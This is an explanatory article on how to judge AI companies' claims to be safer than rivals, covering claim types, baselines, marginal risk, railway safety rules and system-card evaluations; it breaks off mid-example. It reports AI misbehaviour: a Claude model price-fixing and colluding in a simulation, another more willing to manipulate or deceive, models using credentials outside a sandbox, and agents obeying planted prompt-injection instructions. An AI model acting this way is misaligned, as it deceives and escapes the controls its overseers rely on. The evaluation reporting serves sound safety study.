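# How to judge AI companies' claims to be safer than their rivals

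## What AI companies mean when they say they are safer

A comparative safety claim is a statement that a company, a model or a course of action is safer than a named or implied alternative. Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often make such claims. Their leaders have warned that their own systems could endanger humanity, as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported in September. When asked why they keep building them, they tend to answer that someone else would do the same work with less care. Such claims are old by the industry's standards. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that the men behind the biggest AI labs often presented themselves as more careful and less greedy than the technology leaders who came before them.

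### The companies, the harms and the documents

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. At the end of 2026 the leading ones are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which built the Grok chatbot, compete with them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are not far behind. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), the main division among these developers is in how they release their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models on computers they control and sell access. Meta has published the weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) of some of its models, so that anyone can download,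 inspect and alter them.

"Safety" covers several sorts of harm. One is misuse, as when a criminal gets a model to help break into a bank's computers or make a toxin. Another is accident, where a model damages something during an ordinary task. A model may also act against its makers' intent, for example by getting round a restriction, and the extreme case of this is called loss of control. A model can also harm its users, as when a chatbot deepens someone's despair. These categories overlap. By August 2026, AI models, one of them Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Whether to call such a hack an accident or a case of a model acting against its makers' intent depends on the details.

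Much of the evidence behind comparative claims comes from documents that the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and May 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version since 2024. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a second document that explains how its practices correspond to new laws. OpenAI (2026) covers areas including cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are severe, large-scale dangers, so a company can follow its framework fully and still run a chatbot that is bad for a lonely teenager.

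A system card, which Google calls a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Some of Anthropic's cards also compare its models with rivals' on particular tests. System cards can be candid. In those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic admitted that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. A Risk Report is broader, assessing the catastrophic risks from all of Anthropic's models together. Anthropic introduced these periodic reports in February 2026, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request an outside review of them.

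### Four kinds of claim

An AI company that says "we are safer" can mean at least four things, each with its own baseline for comparing risk.

| Kind | What the company asserts | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Model claim | This model behaves better than that one | Under the same conditions, model A causes a given harm less often than model B |
| Company claim | This company takes more care than that one | Company A's testing, security, contracts and oversight guard against harm better than company B's |
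| Marginal-risk claim | Our model adds little risk, because others already pose it | The risk with everyone's models including A's, minus the risk with everyone else's alone, is close to zero |
| Frontier claim | The world is safer with us at the frontier than without us | The risk with company A at the frontier is lower than the risk had A stayed out and someone else held its place |

Model claims and company claims compare two things that exist, so an outsider with enough access could check them. Marginal-risk claims and frontier claims are harder to check. A marginal-risk claim depends on an estimate of what the world would be like without one model. The same reasoning supports competitor clauses, the passages in some safety frameworks that make a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do. A frontier claim depends on a guess about the counterfactual developer, meaning whoever would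 hold the company's place if it had stayed out, and nobody can inspect that developer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders made claims of this sort when they started their companies.

Companies and their admirers often treat one of these claims as proof of another, as though a well-behaved model proved that the company is careful, or a careful company proved that the world is safer. None of the four claims implies any other. Four hypothetical companies illustrate this, since each can truthfully make a different one of the claims but none of the other three.

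Suppose a company's chatbot refuses dangerous requests more reliably than its main rival's, so the company's claim to have the safer model is true. But the company protects its computers less well than the rival does, so thieves could copy the model and remove the refusals. The model is also far more capable than any other available, so the thieves would gain abilities they could not get elsewhere. And if the company had stayed out of the market, a more cautious developer would have taken its place.

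A company might test for months, pay for outside audits and have better security than its rival, so that its claim to be the safer company is true. Its model, an ambitious new design, could still go wrong more often than the rival's simpler one and pose dangers that no existing model does. The company's commercial success could also have pushed the whole industry to move faster than it otherwise would have.

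A company can truthfully claim low marginal risk even if it has taken no care over safety. For example, it might release an untested model that refuses no requests and is nearly a copy of one anyone can already download. The release adds almost no danger, but the model behaves worse than the leading closed models and doesn't make the world safer.

A company's frontier claim can be true even if all its other safety claims are false. Suppose the models already on the market carry a 2% chance of a disaster each year. A new company, with sloppier practices and a worse-behaved model than the market leader, raises that to 3%. That increases the risk by half, so the company cannot claim that its marginal risk is small. But if it had stayed out, a reckless developer would have hired its engineers and won its customers, and the chance would have been 5%. The company's presence therefore makes the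 world safer by two percentage points.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index that grades developers on their practices. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first of nine companies in the summer 2026 edition. The same reviewers faulted it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. The link is unconfirmed, but a high grade for a company's practices does not show what customers do with its model.

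### What OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google have claimed

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute about limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered the government to stop dealing with the company, and the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Standard's *OpenAI details layered protections in US defense department pact* reported that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work that evening. The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

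That is a company claim, since it concerns contract terms and working arrangements more than a model's behaviour. OpenAI supported it by saying that its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, where they might power autonomous weapons. It also said that it would run its own safety software and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved. It named three red lines (mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions) and said Anthropic's public statement contained two.

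The comparison is hard to check, because OpenAI quoted passages from its own contract and none from Anthropic's, and it hedged one version of the claim with "based on what we know". The quoted passages are also looser than the red lines. They allow "all lawful purposes", and they bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording against domestic surveillance, including surveillance through personal data bought from commercial brokers. So when OpenAI ranked its agreement above all earlier ones, the agreement lacked one of the protections OpenAI now advertises. Counting guardrails is also a poor way to compare agreements, because a weak guardrail counts as much as a strong one.

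Elon Musk's best-known comparison is a claim about models. In a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, recorded in September 2025 and made public early the next year, he said that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" and that people apparently had because of ChatGPT. The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has 'Cleaner Track Record'* reported the remark. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety* describes the lawsuits behind it, several of them alleging that ChatGPT's answers had contributed to severe distress and in some cases to suicide. These allegations alone don't establish that ChatGPT was the cause, and a chatbot can do harm without anyone suing. Musk also left out exposure, meaning how much people use each product. If two chatbots were equally dangerous per user, one with twenty times the users would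 have about twenty times the deaths.

Musk had also picked the harm on which Grok looked best. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Grok's tendency to post racist messages, make sexual images of adults without their consent and generate explicit images of children had not yet come up in that week's trial. Even if Musk was right about suicides, it would not follow that Grok is safer than ChatGPT.

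Meta makes a frontier claim. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a balance of power the foundation of safety. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to find and repair flaws, and computers would end up more secure than they are today. On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. Zuckerberg added that most other labs build for companies and governments, so their lead would favour institutions over individuals, whereas Meta's would favour individuals.

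The argument rests on thought experiments and on the record of open-source software, which Zuckerberg says is more secure because more people can look for its weaknesses. It holds only if defenders move at least as fast as attackers. That is plausible for software, which its owners can patch in days, but much less plausible for a new pathogen. Zuckerberg partly conceded this when he wrote that biological and chemical risk calls for extra humility, because there are few precedents, and that the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. But once Meta has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Zuckerberg sounded warier a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

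Meta also uses the word in an unusual sense. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems. His essay does discuss loss of control, but his remedy for that is also many competing systems that check one another. In the interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralization worried him more than any specific risk that others raise. Someone who ranks the dangers differently could accept all his facts and still conclude that open release makes the world less safe.

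Google's claim is the most modest of these. Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date" in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards*, a post of 20 May 2025. This is a claim about models, and it compares Gemini 2.5 only with Google's own earlier ones, so it leaves open how Gemini compares with ChatGPT or Claude. The post is mainly about indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI system reading it will obey them. Google's report on its responsible-AI work (2026) likewise describes testing its systems against its own policies.

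### Who hears these claims

Customers are the most obvious audience for safety claims. A parent may choose one chatbot over another for a child because its maker says it is safer, and a government department may switch suppliers for the same reason. Companies can also be sued over these claims, because buyers act on them. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that eight American state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. No court has yet tested the allegations.

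Safety claims also reach potential recruits, who matter a good deal because the field is short of experts. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Employees who join because they care about safety can also resign over it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, was among the protesters outside its headquarters when its shares began trading in November.

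Legislators may use these claims to decide whom to regulate and how strictly. The Meta essay lists requests to government, including no policy that delays American model releases by even a month, no restrictions on foreign open models, and freedom to practise distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A legislator who believes that wide release makes AI safe has a reason to grant these requests. Matt Lane of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, whom Chan and Ortutay quote, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters but said that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

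Investors may pay more for a company they expect to win cautious customers and stay out of trouble. On the day Anthropic went public, its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture from the stage at Nasdaq. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of trading. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also had investors in mind when it timed *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) for the eve of the offering.

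### Why "safer" does not mean "safe"

Calling a model or company "safer" ranks it against others, but doesn't establish that it is "safe", meaning that its absolute risk, the whole risk it poses, is low enough to accept. Suppose one model helps with 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and its rival with 2 in 1,000. The first is half as likely to help, but if people send it a million such requests a year, it will still help with 1,000 of them. If its reputation for safety then brings it five million of these requests a year while the rival still gets one million, it will help with 5,000 and the rival with 2,000, even though it is still the safer model per request.

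Google's engineers draw the same distinction about their own product. Almost a year after the company called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that can be solved once and left behind. Krishan notes that the index that ranked Anthropic first also found the industry as a whole failing on existential safety, its measure of preparation for the worst outcomes.

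A person can therefore consistently think that Anthropic is the most careful frontier developer and agree with the Center for AI Safety that it is not a safe company, because what it is trying to build may be too dangerous for anyone to build. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic's spokesperson replied to such criticism by describing a comparative aim, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In its prospectus, where it had to describe the risks themselves, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

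## Safer than what: choosing the baseline

A company can be safer than one alternative and more dangerous than another, so its claim to be safer means little until the company states its baseline. Companies and their critics mostly choose among six baselines, each suited to a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI at all | How much danger does the model add to a world of books, search engines and human helpers? |
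| Human performance | Does the model make fewer mistakes than a person, or have more dangerous skills? |
| The models of a fixed past year | How far has the risk moved since then? |
| The company's own last model | Is the new release better or worse than the one it replaces? |
| A rival's model | Which of the products on offer is safer? |
| An absolute limit | Is the risk low enough to accept? |

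### What each baseline can show

Comparison with no AI works best for dangers that existed before AI. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (early 2024), OpenAI recruited 100 people, half of them biology experts with PhDs, to test whether a model gave people more access to dangerous information than the internet already did. Analysts can't stage a real attack for comparison, so they have to estimate the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating each number in a scenario first without AI, from historical rates, incident reports and experts' corrections, and then with AI. The difference is the marginal risk. Loss of control has no such baseline to subtract, because the risk doesn't exist without AI.

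A human baseline depends on which human the company picks. A model that suggests fewer wrong drug doses than a tired trainee may still suggest more than a specialist does. In a 2025 position paper, Wei, Paskov and colleagues argued that comparisons between models and people need more rigour and openness, and provided a checklist for reporting them.

A fixed year gives a baseline that does not move. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, bases one biological threshold on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for judging help with new kinds of weapon. Both companies use a past year to judge how much a model could help an attacker. A company advertising its model could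 use the same year to show that the model behaves better than an old one, but that is a different claim. A 2026 model may refuse dangerous requests far more often than a 2023 model did and still give much more help with the few it answers.

A company knows its own previous model better than it knows any other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes the usual method of comparison in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one the company has already assessed, the company infers that the new model is less risky in that respect. The reliability of this inference depends on how accurate the earlier assessment was.

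The strength of a claim to be safer than rivals depends largely on whether the company means the best, the average or the worst of them. Suppose four rivals' models cause 1, 2, 3 and 10 serious harms per million conversations, an average of 4. A company whose model causes 3.5 can truthfully say it is safer than the industry average, although three of its four rivals do better.

A system's safety can be judged against an absolute limit instead of a rival. European railways have such a limit for technical systems whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe. Van Veen explains in *Is it safe enough?* (2014) that a railway need not reduce the risk further if the failure happens no more than once per billion operating hours. AI has few limits of this kind. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage,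 but that definition doesn't limit how likely the harm may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", a cap on the expected harm from a system over a set period. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. It can rise even if the model stays the same, for instance if more people start using the model.

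### The case for marginal risk, and risk creep

Most developers rely on marginal risk, and one good reason to do so is that it is easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has the data to estimate their absolute probability with confidence. A tester can still give two models the same thousand requests and compare how often each one helps. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. They often don't know the old process's true error rate, but they can still compare the two.

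Marginal risk also shows what a decision would change. If the chance of a major cyberattack this year is 30% without a certain model and 31% with it, keeping the model off the market lowers the risk by one percentage point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore favors marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

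Risk can build up unnoticed when the baseline moves with each release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. If ten releases in a row use the full allowance, all ten pass and the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. If the rule compared every release with the original model instead, the second would fail because it is 21% riskier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, as it does in this example.

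*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) names two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that the policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

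The Forum's June 2025 survey of its members supports this. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before counting safeguards. Microsoft compared a model with the tools available at the time, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled something that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. Suppose a new model gives a would-be poisoner as much help as an open-weight model released the month before. Microsoft's comparison would show no added risk and a comparison with the 2023 baseline might show a lot, but both companies could report their results as "marginal risk".

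A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Forum notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a textbook published in 2025 explains a dangerous technique, a comparison with 2023 would attribute to the model knowledge that anyone can now get from the book. The Forum adds that a company holding to a fixed standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a related argument when it dropped its promise to bring its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever others did. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

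That argument explains why a company might keep going, but it doesn't reduce the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if every company counts the risk it expects from competitors as part of the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Competitor clauses apply the same reasoning to safeguards, and Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk would stay level under them.

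A small marginal risk figure can be misleading. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. In a comment, a reader imagined three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it is still 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

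A company can avoid much of this by publishing two figures, one measured against a fixed year's baseline and one against the models now available. Alaga and Chen ask developers at least to say which baseline they are using, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small.

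### The railway rule: at least as safe as what exists

Railway engineers have a rule that guards against some of these problems. GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. According to Global Railway Review, the common European method of 2009 made it one of three ways to show that a significant change is acceptable. A railway can follow written codes of practice, compare the new system with an equivalent one, or, where neither is possible, estimate the risk explicitly.

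France applies a closely related rule, GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), to metros, trams and secondary railways. *Principe GAME* (2022), from STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, sets out how to choose the reference system. The reference must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety flaw. It must do a comparable job in comparable conditions, so a builder compares a metro with another metro, not with a tram. If technical standards have risen since engineers designed the reference, the builder must meet the newer standards or justify each departure from them. State inspectors must also accept the reference.

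Being no worse than the worst competitor is a much weaker test. If three tram networks cause 1, 2 and 6 serious accidents per million journeys, a new network expected to cause 5 would beat the worst of them, but the French rule would not accept that worst network as a reference. STRMTG says that matching an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new one. As Williams and colleagues remark, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

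Two of the French rules limit what a rail builder may count as a safety gain. First, the builder may not claim credit for travellers who switch from road to rail, even if the switch saves lives, because that would lower the standard for future railways. A frontier AI company asks for much the same credit when it argues that its customers would otherwise use something worse. Second, the builder may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with fewer individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. An AI company would break the same principle if it offset a higher risk of a pandemic with fewer rude answers.

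The rule is hard to apply to AI. Developers often replace a model within months, so few models would have been in service for two years, and a model with new abilities may have no comparable predecessor. In that case, the French guide calls for an explicit risk analysis. Van Veen warns that such an analysis of something wholly new rests largely on educated guesses. The EU's rules for AI developers contain a related idea, the "safe reference model".

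### One model, several verdicts

A made-up example shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline. Lab A's current model causes 2 serious harms per million conversations and lab B's causes 4. But A has five times the traffic, so while B's model causes 4 harms in a million conversations, A's causes 10 in five million. The example also includes two of A's older models: the previous one, which was more cautious and less capable, and the one from 2023, which had crude safeguards. The figures for each model cover a period of the same length.

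| Model | Harms per million conversations | Conversations (millions) | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, current | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Lab B, current | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Lab A, previous | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Lab A, 2023 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

A's current model has half the rate of harm of lab B's but two and a half times the total. It is worse than A's previous model on both measures, with double the rate and more than double the total, but better than the 2023 model on both. A could therefore accurately advertise its model as "six times safer than in 2023", and a critic could just as accurately reply that it is twice as dangerous as the one it replaced. Using an absolute limit as the baseline still requires choosing a measure. Under a limit of 3 harms per million conversations, A would pass and B would fail, while a limit of 5 harms in total would reverse the result.

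Someone choosing between the two chatbots should look at the rate of harm, since other people's conversations do not make their own more dangerous. A health ministry planning for casualties needs the total. Neither figure measures how much harm A adds or prevents, because that depends on what its users would do without it. If they would all have used B, their five million conversations would have caused 20 harms instead of 10, so A has prevented 10. If they would have used no chatbot and come to no such harm, A has caused 10.

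Rates are also hard to check, because outsiders seldom know the exposure. Santoro argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that self-driving cars are the one field of AI where outsiders largely know it. Even with full data, someone must decide what counts as one use. In a hospital, Santoro notes, it could be each output of the system, each decision it informs or each patient encounter, and every choice gives a different rate. Rates for chatbots also depend on this choice. If B's conversations contain twice as many messages as A's, the two labs cause harm at the same rate per message.

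### Signs of a baseline picked to flatter

The clearest warning sign is a claim that doesn't name the model used for comparison. "Safer than other leading models" could refer to the best rival or the worst, and nobody can repeat the test. The French guide requires a builder to identify the reference system and its configuration exactly. For an AI model, that would mean giving the version, the date and the settings, including which safeguards were switched on.

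Even when a company names the rival model it tested against, that model may be out of date. If a company launches a model in November and compares it with one that a competitor replaced in August, it has shown only that its model is safer than one few people still use. Sometimes the reason is innocent, such as a rival launching a new model a week before publication. The company can then say so and repeat the test with the new model.

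A change of measure between releases can also hide a decline in safety. In the example above, lab A might report harms per million conversations when it launches one model and the share of dangerous test requests refused when it launches the next. Readers would not learn that the first figure had doubled. Companies have to retire tests that have become too easy, but they can run the old and new models on both tests once to link the two series of results.

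A company may compare only the harms on which it does well, as Elon Musk did when he compared Grok with ChatGPT only on suicides. An overall score can hide the same choice, because whoever sets the weights decides how many small improvements make up for one serious failing. A reader can check for omitted harms by listing those in the company's safety framework and latest system card, then seeing which are missing from the comparison.

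## Claims about a model: testing rivals side by side

Claims about models are the easiest safety comparisons to check, because a tester can give models from different developers the same tasks under the same conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted partners. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers." An aligned model acts as its makers and users intend, without deceiving them or helping people do harm.

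### How a conversation becomes a score

The card's direct comparison with rivals used Petri, a free testing program. Anthropic created it, and Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, now maintains it. Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the comparison together.

A Petri test starts with a list of scenarios, 173 in this case. In one, the model being tested might manage a company's email and come across signs of fraud. Another AI model, called the investigator, acts out the scenario with it. The investigator writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, so no real email goes out. The investigators here were Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

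Another AI model, the judge, then reads the whole exchange and scores it. The three judges in this comparison were Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored misaligned behaviour in general, cooperation with misuse, deception of the user, flattery, encouragement of delusions, and remarks by the tested model that it might be in a test. The testers averaged the scores across the three judges and then across all the scenarios. This gave each tested model one number per measure, and lower was better.

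An average can hide the result that matters most. Suppose the judges score two models on 173 scenarios, using a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10. The first model scores 1 in 172 scenarios and 10 in the other, where it helps plan a murder. Its average is 1.05. The second scores 1 in 156 scenarios and 2 in the other 17, where it flatters the user a little. Its average is 1.10, so it ranks as less aligned than the first.

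Anthropic says the absolute scores in its larger in-house audit, which used about 1,450 scenarios in June, partly reflect its choice of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. But that choice can also change how the models rank, just as the weights in an overall score can.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all the Petri measures, ahead of competing models. The text doesn't name those competitors or give their scores, which appear only in a chart. Anthropic compared Claude with its rivals using Petri, the less realistic of its two tests, which simulates everything. Its in-house audit gives models real tools on isolated computers, but Anthropic designed that audit for Claude. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the summary: across 173 simulated scenarios, Claude models had better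 average results than the competitors tested.

### What the newest system cards compare

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both summed up their alignment tests by comparing new models with their own earlier ones, much as Google had done with Gemini 2.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reported that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5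 and 39% for Mythos 5.

OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra was much broader than the comparison it put first. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In the system card, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better aligned than its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The sample is large and the result is useful, but the comparison includes no rival's model.

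Simula, a Norwegian research institute that analyzed the June card, said Anthropic discloses more than its competitors about how its models compare with theirs. Simula also concluded that Anthropic had overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated how serious some of the safety regressions were.

### Results that went against the tester

A comparison deserves more trust when it makes the company publishing it look bad, since the company had no reason to bias the test in that direction. Early in 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the organisations using it. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quotes one of the findings. In certain tests that told the model to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, Opus 4.6 seemed "more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants" than earlier models from Anthropic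 and other developers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* still rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

The June card reports another unfavourable result, from an outside tester called Andon Labs. It had models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them that only the most profitable would stay in operation. Fable 5 was the only model to start fixing prices when it played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then went ahead. It also sent the other models about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. Even after adjusting for the number of emails, its rate of collusion was more than double that of Opus 4.8. It did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

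Mythos 5 could have the best average on Petri and still behave worse than GPT-5.5 in a vending-machine price war, because the two tests measure different things. A shop owner who wants an AI system to negotiate with suppliers should give more weight to the vending-machine results than to the Petri average.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in June and July 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models with some safeguards switched off. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Anthropic chose those tests, so bias towards its own models can't explain the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly in cooperating with harmful requests. Neither company's models were consistently safer,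 so a customer would have needed to know which model was on offer. Both companies have since replaced all these models, but the method is still good.

### Tests run by outsiders

Gray Swan, a security company, tests how well models resist indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Google tries to block in Gemini. It built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's American counterpart and model developers. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people wrote attacks against leading models. It then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many models and set them in 37 scenarios covering coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. A successful attack makes the model do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or deleting files.

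Anthropic published the results in its September card. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The figure for the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gaps that large are hard to attribute to chance.

The conditions were not quite equal, however. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special protections against prompt injection, but with the filters that block dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests. It tested rivals through their public services, which may have had extra protections of their own. Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the screen-based scenarios, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. Anthropic also left out every model the competitors had attacked directly, since such models tend to do worse on attacks written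 for them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the list is not a ranking of every model on the market.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In a test using a common jailbreak, a form of words meant to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party. The department had a stake in the outcome, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Even considerable bias would not explain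 the whole gap between 94% and 8%, but all these models are now more than a year old.

A fourth kind of tester sells its assessments to customers. One such firm, Artificial Analysis, asks AI models factual questions and records how often they guess when they do not know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

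The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which could suggest that 59% of Astra's answers are false. In fact it divides wrong answers only by the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, leaving out all those it got right. A model that knows a great deal can therefore have a high rate and still give few wrong answers, as in this invented example:

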